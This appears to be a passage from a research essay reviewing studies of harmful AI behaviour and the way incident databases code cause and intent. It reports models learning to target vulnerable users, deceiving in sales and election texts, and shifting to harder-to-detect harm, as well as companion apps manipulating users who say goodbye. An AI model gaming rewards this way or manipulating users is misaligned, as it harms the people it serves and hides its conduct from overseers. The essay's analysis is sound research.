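In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful desires, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward when the two groups want different things. The descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, but the result held even when the researchers removed that clue.

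Two attempted fixes worked only in part. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

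The fixes changed the data around the reward but not the reward, and harmful behaviour persisted, sometimes in a new form. This is good evidence that the training signal caused it. It is weaker evidence about real products, because the researchers built simulated users who rewarded harmful answers, and they describe the feedback in the smoking-style conversations as unrealistic. Their experiment shows what a model can learn if some people give such ratings, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

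The study also makes it harder to judge whether a developer took care. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training, and no difference when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data even improved the scores. Williams and colleagues expected the harmful behaviour but were surprised that filtering worked so poorly. A developer that relied on those tests before the study was published in November 2024 could have missed the problem in good faith, but a clean result on a general benchmark has been a much weaker excuse since then.

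### Competing for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two texts. The simpler training method taught the models using the texts that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained them to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

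A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for misrepresentation and other harmful content. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. The summary's election figures combine results from different models. The table compares each model with its own untrained version, using text feedback throughout.

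| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

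The much-quoted 188.6 percent rise in disinformation is Qwen's result in the social media task, where the rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. Disinformation remained uncommon despite the large relative increase. Populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media task also rose in both models.

With the same simulated audience and method, Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou acknowledge this exception, but their claim that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong. Competitive reward seems to make deception more likely, but the result also depends on the starting model.

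Qwen's sales pitches are puzzling for a different reason, because they became more deceptive while winning hardly any more customers. Fine-tuning itself may account for some of the increase in deception, since the main comparison is with untrained models rather than models given the same amount of training on randomly chosen texts. The simulated audience was at least somewhat realistic. When real people compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. That test measured which description would make them more likely to buy, not whether they felt misled.

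### What companion apps reply when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps on the market that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In each of 200 trials per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers checked each reply for manipulation, which included guilt, hints that the user would miss something, ignoring the farewell, and role-played physical restraint.

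The study found manipulation in 59.0 percent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57.0 percent from Talkie, 31.0 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai. It found none in the 200 replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's average of 37.4 percent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2 percent.

Users say goodbye on all six apps, and Flourish responds without manipulation, so a companion chatbot does not have to manipulate users who are leaving. The variation points to how companies design their products. It does not establish that business models are the cause, although the other five apps sold premium add-ons when the researchers tested them and three of those carried advertising. Flourish is only one app, and the apps may use different models and training data. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai,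 the researchers also picked from popular characters, which users may have made popular because they were clingy.

No one can tell from the replies whether a developer wrote "persuade users to stay" in an instruction, a character's creator did, or the model learned to do this in training. If a developer wrote the instruction, the tendency would not be emergent. A coder would need the system prompt and the training records to decide, but the company could have run the same test of 200 farewells itself whether or not the tendency was emergent.

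To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a neutral reply sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also increased engagement. Curiosity explained much of this hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

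A system that counted those extra messages as success would reward tactics that irritate users. The tactics may not serve the company either, since De Freitas and colleagues found in a further experiment that they made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. A company that measures engagement over only a few minutes could end up with a tendency that loses it customers in later months.

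### How sycophantic models are in 2026

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

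They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were keener to use the model again. These are intentions after a single conversation, so they are weak evidence about months of use, but they show that people can prefer answers that distort their judgement.

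The Decoder pointed out that even the least sycophantic of the 11 models far exceeded the human rate. When models from competing companies share a fault, the likely cause is something they have in common, such as similar training methods or similar training text.

A later study by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found much more variation. It counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. Across 14 models, the newest from early 2026, the rate ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, with some Claude models close to zero. The two studies measure different things, and a model can be careful about false claims but still too quick to approve of someone's behaviour. But a gap that wide means developers' choices greatly affect at least one kind of sycophancy.

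Low scores on test questions do not guarantee low rates in use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied 37,657 real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A company would also struggle to say what the correct answer is on spirituality.

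Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Agreement rose in all 14 models, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Many assistants now add remembered details about the user to the conversation, so a company can increase sycophancy by adding a memory feature, without retraining the model or rewarding engagement.

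### Flattery without an engagement goal

Sycophancy can also begin before a model is trained on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports three sycophancy benchmarks, run at each major stage of training on three models whose developers had published their training recipes. Sycophancy was usually well established once the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers, which happens before preference training. This fits the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, because their mechanism amplifies agreement that the model already shows. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests that developers should intervene in the text and example answers, while Shapira and colleagues' account suggests intervening in the reward.

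*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers an even more innocent explanation, that models revise their answers based on what appears in the conversation and treat a user's opinion as one more piece of information. When a prompt also contained a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models agreed with the source more often than with the user. A tendency only to please the user would not produce this result. The paper also warns that removing sycophancy may make models less responsive to context in general, so a developer that leaves some of it in place is not necessarily neglecting the problem.

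Well-meant instructions can have the same result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, they trained a small Llama model once with rules that promoted the value and once with rules that promoted its opposite. The version trained to promote the value was more sycophantic in all 20 pairs, but by an average of only 3 percentage points. It is unclear whether this sycophancy counts as "unspecified", because a written rule did reward agreement, but a model wrote the rule and the person who requested it had asked only for harmony.

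The same researchers doubt that human raters simply love flattery. In three large collections of ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. But on false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the better of two answers, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values. A company's choice of whom to ask, and how, therefore affects what its model learns.

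A company might reply that it is only giving people what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users valued its validation as emotional support, while others thought its praise had become meaningless. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment, gives companies a stronger defence. The ordinary model's language was measurably sycophantic, but its advice made people's answers more accurate on average where there was a correct answer. The researchers also found little evidence that competition or users' choices push companies towards more harmful sycophancy. Advice brought people's choices closer together, though making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect.

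These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who studied quarrels instead of questions with right answers, but they count against treating sycophancy as proof of an engagement motive. A model may flatter because of the text it learned from, because its developer wanted it to sound warm, or because users rewarded flattery. To attribute the tendency to engagement optimisation, a coder would need a comparison of the same model with and without the engagement signal. Developers can usually make that comparison, since they keep earlier versions and test new ones against them, but outsiders rarely can.

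## How taxonomies and incident databases record intent

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal comparisons, so most coders work from news reports, company statements and court filings. They also use a form whose definitions can decide the answer. The program that labelled the ChatGPT mental health entry "AI" and "Unintentional" was applying the Causal Taxonomy from the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They designed the taxonomy to sort risks that other people had described in writing. Its later use on real events explains some of its trouble with harms that have joint causes.

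### From eight pathways to three fields

The scheme began as a small table in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which sorted AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. People could make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment could make it dangerous, or it could become dangerous independently by modifying itself. Each could happen before or after deployment, which makes eight pathways. Examples include a saboteur altering code and a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

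One of Yampolskiy's examples comes close to the April 2025 update. His list of mistakes before deployment includes "disproportionate weights in the fitness function", the score that training tries to raise. OpenAI's teams reportedly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. A company that wants more daily users is not an obvious fit for his taxonomy, though, because he worried most about people who build malicious AI deliberately. Yampolskiy also conceded that problems can enter both before and after deployment, and that most types of problem could fit several categories. He put each type where he thought it most likely to occur.

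Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from this table because it was simple, comprehensive and often cited. They split its causes into two fields, cause and intent, tried the result on samples of risks and revised it three times. Coders found "cause" too broad because intent and timing also seemed to be causes, so the team replaced it with "actor". An expert reviewer then objected that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors, and the team changed "actor" to "entity".

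Another revision matters more for joint-cause harms. The early draft had separate values for "both" and "unclear" in every field. The team found that most clearly described risks fitted one of two main values, so it kept those two and put everything else under "Other". The final definitions are short:

| Field | Main values | "Other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A decision or action by humans, or by an AI system, causes the risk | The risk arises from human-AI interaction, or the entity is ambiguous or unspecified |
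| Intent | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional) | The description does not clearly specify intent |
| Timing | The risk occurs before deployment, or after it | The risk spans both phases, or the description gives no clear time |

Each risk gets one value per field, and a risk that spans several values gets "Other". Coders follow the source's description of the risk and do not infer an intent that it leaves out. One person coded each risk for the repository and discussed it with the team when necessary.

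Following the author's wording makes sense in a literature review. If a paper says only that AI may infringe people's privacy, there is no specific event to investigate, and a coder who guessed at motives would be inventing them. An incident has facts to investigate, and people with opposing interests describe them. A coder who applied this rule to Florida's complaint would enter "Intentional", because Florida alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate users. If the same coder had only OpenAI's posts, the entry would be "Unintentional". Both entries would follow the rule, regardless of what happened inside OpenAI.

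### Whose goal, whose expectation and which outcome

The definition of "intentional" does not specify whose goal counts, so the repository can code a risk as intentional even if no person intended or expected it. One group of risks concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. Slattery and colleagues coded 52 percent of these as intentional, nearly always with AI as the entity. A coder classifying HH could pick OpenAI's stated goal of a more intuitive personality, the product team's interest in return rates, or the approval that training had taught the model to win.

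It is also unclear who has to expect the outcome. Before the launch, the Model Behavior team reportedly thought HH was too eager to validate users. If one team's expectation is enough, OpenAI expected the flattery. If the expectation has to come from the people who approved the launch, the answer depends on how seriously they took the testers' doubts, which nobody outside the company knows.

The intent code probably depends most on which outcome the coder chooses. OpenAI had good reason to expect more return visits, because the A/B test had shown them. Some of its staff expected the model to flatter users. Nothing public suggests that anyone expected ChatGPT to endorse a user's decision to stop taking medication. These outcomes belong to one chain of events, but a coder could reasonably enter "Intentional" for the return visits and "Unintentional" for the endorsement. The problem hardly arises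 with a paper about risks, because the author has already named the outcome, whereas an incident report usually describes several.

"Expected" also has no defined probability threshold. In everyday speech, people expect an outcome if they think it more likely than not. Tort law's substantial certainty standard requires a much higher probability, so a coder could label an outcome intentional under the taxonomy when a court would call the same conduct reckless.

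The entity field has a gap that matters even more for responsibility, because "Human" covers both developers who choose poor training data and people who use a system improperly. If someone becomes dependent on a chatbot, "Human, Unintentional" could mean that the company misjudged its product or that the user trusted it too much, so the code doesn't show which of them was responsible.

The way a coder frames the subject can also influence the answer. Besides its causes, the repository sorts each risk by the kind of harm, and a case like HH could go in several places. Slattery and colleagues list fine-tuning that encourages sycophancy among the sources of false information. Emotional dependence belongs under overreliance, and releasing an unsafe system in a race with rivals belongs under competitive dynamics. The risks already in those groups have very different codes:

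| Group of risks | Entity: human / AI / other | Intent: intentional / unintentional / other |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 4% / 87% / 9% | 9% / 58% / 32% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% / 23% / 32% | 12% / 58% / 30% |
| Competitive dynamics | 65% / 10% / 25% | 40% / 45% / 15% |

HH can be seen as a source of falsehoods or as a rushed release. Most writers blame the AI for the first kind of risk and people for the second, which they often treat as intentional. These percentages only reflect how writers describe such risks, so they don't show which framing is right for HH.

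### Joint causes and missing information under one label

The MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 by December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The current version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of them for cause. They coded 35 percent as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional and 30 percent as "Other". They coded the responsible entity as human for 38 percent, AI for 42 percent and "Other" for 20 percent. An earlier version with 1,612 risks had almost the same split, with 34, 35 and 31 percent for intent and 39, 41 and 20 percent for entity.

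The team counted descriptions of risks, not instances of harm, so a paper that divides privacy into ten kinds adds ten entries instead of one. The even split between intentional and unintentional means that writers discuss both about equally often, and it can't be used to estimate how often companies intend harm.

"Other" is the natural code for a joint-cause harm, but it also covers every risk whose author did not specify intent. The paper's examples for the intent field include both kinds. One warns that an AI system might infringe privacy, intentionally or unintentionally, through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws. Another says that external tools create trust and privacy problems, without indicating anyone's intent. In the early draft, a coder could have entered "both" for the first and "unclear" for the second, but the two now share the code "Other".

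About 440 of the coded risks have "Other" for intent. Probably few of these have two causes, but no one can tell from the code how many do. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from human decisions and AI behaviour together, but note that existing taxonomies rarely cover such interactions explicitly. About 8 percent of the coded risks have "Other" in all three fields, so their codes give no information about cause.

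The definition of "Other" for entity also varies between sources. The main table of the 2026 paper mentions human-AI interaction, which would suit HH well. The paper's supplement refers only to an entity that is neither human nor AI, or is ambiguous. The MIT AI Risk Repository's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses "some other reason or ambiguous". The AI Incident Database copied the supplement's wording, under which coders look for the "main cause" and so have less reason to record two causes.

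That may help to explain a striking difference. In the incident database, where a program based on work by Simon Mylius assigned the codes, "Other" has almost disappeared:

| Code | Risks in the repository | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 35% | 416 (42%) |
| Unintentional | 35% | 560 (57%) |
| Other intent | 30% | 12 (1%) |
| Human | 38% | 281 (28%) |
| AI | 42% | 699 (71%) |
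| Other entity | 20% | 8 (1%) |

News stories usually contain more detail than a line in a list of risks, so some of this drop is expected. The program may also tend to give definite answers. A researcher who searched the database for joint-cause harms under "Other" would find at most 20 of 988 incidents and would miss the ChatGPT mental health entry.

The same counts show that it matters in practice, as well as in theory, whose goal is coded as the intent. The program marked 416 incidents as intentional but named humans or "Other" as the main cause of only 289. Even if all 289 were marked intentional, at least 127 incidents must combine "AI" with "Intentional". Some of these may be frauds in which the program took the AI's output as the cause and the fraudster's plan as the intent. If so, the two fields describe different actors, and a reader who combined them would conclude that the AI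 had meant to deceive someone.

### Earlier and rival schemes

The AI Incident Database has used other definitions of intent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, contributed a taxonomy with a field called "Probable level of intent". Its coders entered "Deliberate or expected" if a person or organisation responsible for the system had very probably expected it to behave roughly as it did. They entered "Accident" if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "Unclear" if the evidence was thin or contradictory. The database shows 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and 4 deliberate or expected ones.

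Under this definition, one responsible person's expectation is enough, which settles a question the Causal Taxonomy leaves open. The definition also concerns the system's behaviour instead of the harm. According to the newspaper's account of HH, testers found the model too eager to validate users, and after release it behaved much as they had feared. It is debatable whether the testers count as "responsible" for the system, but a coder could reasonably enter "Deliberate or expected" without believing that anyone foresaw a crisis.

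The CSET taxonomy also had a field for causes inside the system, including a value called "Specification" for behaviour that did not match the designers' true intentions. A coder could therefore have recorded both that someone at OpenAI expected the flattery and that it went against what OpenAI wanted. That fairly describes a joint-cause harm, and the Causal Taxonomy has no equivalent.

CSET's second taxonomy dropped this approach. Its coders instead record whether someone "intentionally developed or deployed" the AI to perform the harm and, if so, whether the reported harm was the expected one. This is close to the legal idea of purpose. A developer who knew that a product would injure people, but did not build it to do so, would be coded the same way as one who had no idea. The change makes coding easier, since harmful purpose is rarer than expectation of harm and usually easier to identify,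 but it also removes the best place to record expected but unwanted harms. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now includes the second CSET taxonomy, the MIT scheme and one called Goals, Methods and Failures, but no longer the first CSET taxonomy.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has no intent field. Pittaras and McGregor designed it to identify the technical causes of incidents, as they describe in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. An annotator records the system's goal, then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal to infer the technology and the likely failures. In one example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The suggested causes include limited training data and a skewed distribution of examples.

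This scheme would suit incidents with joint causes because annotators can give an incident several labels, mark each as "known" or "potential", and attach the passages and reasoning behind it. The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 failure causes each, and roughly half of all the labels were only "potential". An annotator could record OpenAI's tentative diagnosis by labelling the rating signal, the memory changes and the fresher data as separate potential causes. But these causes are all technical. The scheme has no place to record the decision to launch HH despite the testers' doubts, although Pittaras and McGregor planned to add perspectives from people who study governance and ethics.

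The AI Incident Database also has fields, separate from any taxonomy, for the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. These are useful for finding a company's incidents but less useful for dividing responsibility. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, so its choice of training signal and its decision to release the product appear under the same name. Some companies have a looser connection, as in a case about a 17-year-old in Texas who used the companion app Character.AI. According to a report in the database, Google's name appears because of its role in licensing the app's technology.

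The OECD's definition of an AI incident, on which its reporting framework also builds, does not depend on intent. An event qualifies if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. If harm is plausible but has not happened, the event is a hazard. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) applies this definition to ChatGPT and states that the chatbot's sycophancy "has contributed to these harms". Under this definition, coders do not have to determine motives, and the entry can identify sycophancy as a cause without explaining why the model was sycophantic.

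### The chatbot's role in a conversation

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead coded what the chatbot did in relation to the user. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, and found harmful behaviour in 10,371 excerpts and posts, or 29.3 percent of the collection. People choose which screenshots to post, so the proportion in ordinary use could be far lower.

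The researchers distinguish four roles according to who starts the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI takes part. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) summarises them:

- A perpetrator causes the harm directly.
- An instigator encourages the user to cause harm.
- A facilitator provides the means.
- An enabler supports harmful behaviour that the user started.

The roles distinguish a chatbot that praises a plan the user already had from one that proposes the plan, even if the same training produced both replies. Intent codes miss this difference. Zhang and colleagues also argue that users and chatbots can construct a harm together, since the system adapts to what people tell it. This fits sycophancy well, because the user has to supply something for the model to agree with.

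But the scheme is poorly suited to deciding who is responsible for the harm, because it treats the chatbot as a human-like participant and gives the company no role. "Enabler" sounds mild, but a company that trained its model to support whatever users propose may bear more responsibility than one whose model produced a single bizarre suggestion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* shifts attention back to design by examining which traits could cause harm. It notes a tension between building the features that make companionship possible and avoiding the harms they create.

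### Coding the April 2025 update

The table applies each scheme to HH. It uses the accounts from OpenAI and The New York Times except where it mentions Florida. The two middle columns give codes that a careful coder could defend.

| Scheme and field | One code | Another code | Where the coders differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy: pathway | By mistake, before deployment | By mistake, after deployment | Whether to date the mistake from training or from its effect on users |
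| Causal Taxonomy: entity | AI | Human | Whether the main cause was the model's replies or the decisions to train and launch it |
| Causal Taxonomy: intent | Unintentional | Intentional | Whether the outcome is harm to users or more approval and return visits |
| Causal Taxonomy: timing | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment | Whether to code when the tendency arose or when users met it |
| First CSET taxonomy: intent | Accident | Deliberate or expected | Whether the testers count as responsible people who expected the behaviour |
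| Second CSET taxonomy: intent | Not designed to harm | Designed to harm | Whether to accept Florida's unproven allegation |
| Pittaras and McGregor: failure cause | Too much weight on user ratings, "known" | Several changes in combination, "potential" | Whether to follow the newspaper's account or OpenAI's |
| Incident database: roles | OpenAI as developer and deployer | The same | No difference |
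| OECD: type of event | Incident | Hazard | Whether there is enough evidence that this version harmed someone |
| Zhang and colleagues: role | Enabler | Perpetrator | Whether the user or ChatGPT first raised the idea that the user was a divine messenger |

Better evidence could settle some of these rows. Full transcripts would show who raised the idea of a divine messenger, OpenAI's training records might show which change mattered most, and a trial could test Florida's allegation. But two coders could agree on every fact about HH and still fill in the Causal Taxonomy differently because they disagree about which part of the story to code, and more investigation would not resolve that disagreement.

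They could avoid the disagreement by entering "Other" in all three fields, which is arguably what the rule about spanning several values requires. That would be the most accurate code but also the least informative, because HH, about which a good deal is known, would have the same entry as an incident about which nothing is known.

### How the databases describe the chatbot deaths

Records of deaths raise the same difficulties. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after reportedly becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. His mother has sued the company. The incident's title describes the chatbot as "allegedly" influencing him "amid claims of missing guardrails". It therefore includes two causes, the chatbot's conduct and the company's alleged omission, but the entity field allows only one. A coder who follows the title's grammar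 would choose "AI", while one who thinks the missing guardrails were the deciding factor would choose "Human".

Intent is no easier to code, because it depends on which outcome is being coded. If the outcome is the suicide, "Unintentional" is the reasonable code, since nothing in the description suggests that anyone at Character.AI expected a death. But the description also mentions dependence and seemingly romantic conversations. If the outcome is attachment, the code is arguably "Intentional", because a company that offers companion characters has good reason to expect some users to become attached to them. Dependence falls somewhere between the two.

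The ChatGPT mental health entry, which the program labelled "AI" and "Unintentional", covers many people's crises over a period of months. "Unintentional" may be right for all of them, but a single code cannot show which crises happened after the April rollback, when OpenAI knew more about sycophancy than it had before.

The editors' notes on the Texas case are more useful here because they give a timeline, which includes Character.AI raising its app rating from 12+ to 17+ in July 2024 and the Florida lawsuit over Setzer's death that October. A reader can use those dates to work out what the company might have known at each point, whereas none of these schemes attaches dates to its intent codes. The timeline doesn't show why the rating changed. Character.AI may have recognised a danger to younger teenagers, or it may only have been cautious.

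The OECD's monitor has described what appears to be the same death in two ways. *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (OECD, November 2024) describes the chatbot as "directly" contributing to Setzer's suicide, while *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (OECD, December 2024) states that the AI's use "indirectly caused" the harm. The definition of an incident covers both direct and indirect harm, so the event counts either way, but the difference would matter a great deal to anyone using the entries to assign responsibility. The OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

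Incident records can also state allegations as fact. In the OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025), the summary correctly reports that parents of two teenagers allege that ChatGPT and a Character.AI chatbot influenced or coached their children towards self-harm. But the explanation beneath it states that the chatbots' interactions with children "have directly resulted in severe harm, including suicides". Nobody had proved that in court, and the explanation cites no evidence beyond the article it is classifying.

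The OECD entry *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (2025) attributes the platforms' failure to prevent sexual conversations with minors to "malfunction or inadequate use safeguards". This phrase combines an error in the system's behaviour with a company's failure to provide adequate safeguards. It is enough to classify the event as an incident, but it doesn't specify whether the company, the model or both went wrong.

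## How far coders agree about cause and intent

An intent code is useful for counting only if different people would give the same incident the same code. To test this, researchers ask two coders to classify the same incidents separately and measure inter-rater agreement, or how often the codes match. Good agreement suggests that the definitions are clear enough to apply, but the codes could still be wrong because both coders may make the same mistake.

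### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of incidents on which the coders agree, but this can look impressive merely because one code is far more common than the other. Suppose two coders each mark 90 of 100 incidents as unintentional and agree on 84:

| | Second coder: unintentional | Second coder: intentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: unintentional | 82 | 8 | 90 |
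| First coder: intentional | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Coders who handed out the same codes at random would agree on about 82 incidents, because both would choose "unintentional" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and "intentional" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table shows that the coders agreed on only two of the 18 incidents that at least one of them marked as intentional. If each coder had used the two codes equally often, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 84 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

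Kappa can seem too low when one code is rare, because a few disagreements about that code lower it sharply, so it helps to see the full table as well.

Some codes have a natural order, such as a severity scale from 1 to 4, and there a near miss should count for less than a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa handles this by squaring the distance between the two ratings, so that a disagreement of one step costs 1, two steps cost 4 and three steps cost 9. It then compares the total cost with the cost expected by chance:

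weighted κ = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

The categories "intentional", "unintentional" and "other" have no such order, so the weighted version does not help with them. It would suit a scale that ran from negligence up to purpose.

Small samples make either kind of kappa unreliable. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with one drawn from incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, but with only 17 risks, the 90 percent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval includes zero, so the rankings may agree no better than chance.

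### The June 2026 pilot

The AI Incident Tracker is an MIT project that uses a language model to apply the Causal Taxonomy and other schemes to the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot test by the project team. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports on ten incidents and classified each incident under five taxonomies. They followed the same instructions as the program and could not use outside information or prior knowledge of the incidents. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for every rating.

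The team then compared eight language models with that consensus. Four were versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and the others were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. The human baseline was the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion.

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Main measure | How the models first compared with the human baseline |
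|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa | Several models met or exceeded it |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa | Much worse; four models scored below zero |
| Domain of risk | 10 | Exact match | Most were close to it |
| Subdomain of risk | 10 | Exact match | Some fell short by about one incident |
| Causal Taxonomy | 30 | Exact match | All eight were comfortably above it |

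Agreement among the reviewers themselves was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity ("fair" on a widely used scale) and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act ("moderate"). The MIT team attributed the disagreements to incomplete reports, taxonomies that require judgement and differences in the reviewers' experience. With ten ratings, recoding one incident changes an exact-match score by ten percentage points, so the team treated gaps of one or two incidents as noise.

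The causal result is weaker evidence of agreement about intent than it first appears, although the team calls this taxonomy the least difficult of the five for the models. The two reviewers must have disagreed on some of the 30 causal ratings, since no model can beat perfect agreement. Those ratings also pool entity, intent and timing for the ten incidents, and timing is nearly automatic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* shows that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year fall before deployment, so two coders who always entered "Post-deployment" would hardly ever disagree.

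A pooled score can hide weak agreement on intent. In an invented example, two reviewers code ten incidents and agree on timing in all ten, on entity in eight and on intent in six. Their pooled score is 24 out of 30, or 80 percent. In the AI Incident Database, 42 percent of incidents are intentional and 57 percent unintentional. If the reviewers used the intent codes in those proportions, they would agree by chance about half the time, and agreement on six out of ten would give a kappa of about 0.2.

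The comparison also favours the models, because it sets a model's agreement with the consensus against the two reviewers' agreement with each other, which is a harder test. Suppose each reviewer matches the eventual consensus on 85 percent of two-way choices and makes mistakes independently. They will agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of the time. A model that matched the consensus 85 percent of the time would score more than ten points higher while being exactly as accurate as each reviewer. A fairer test would compare the models and each reviewer with a consensus that other people had reached.

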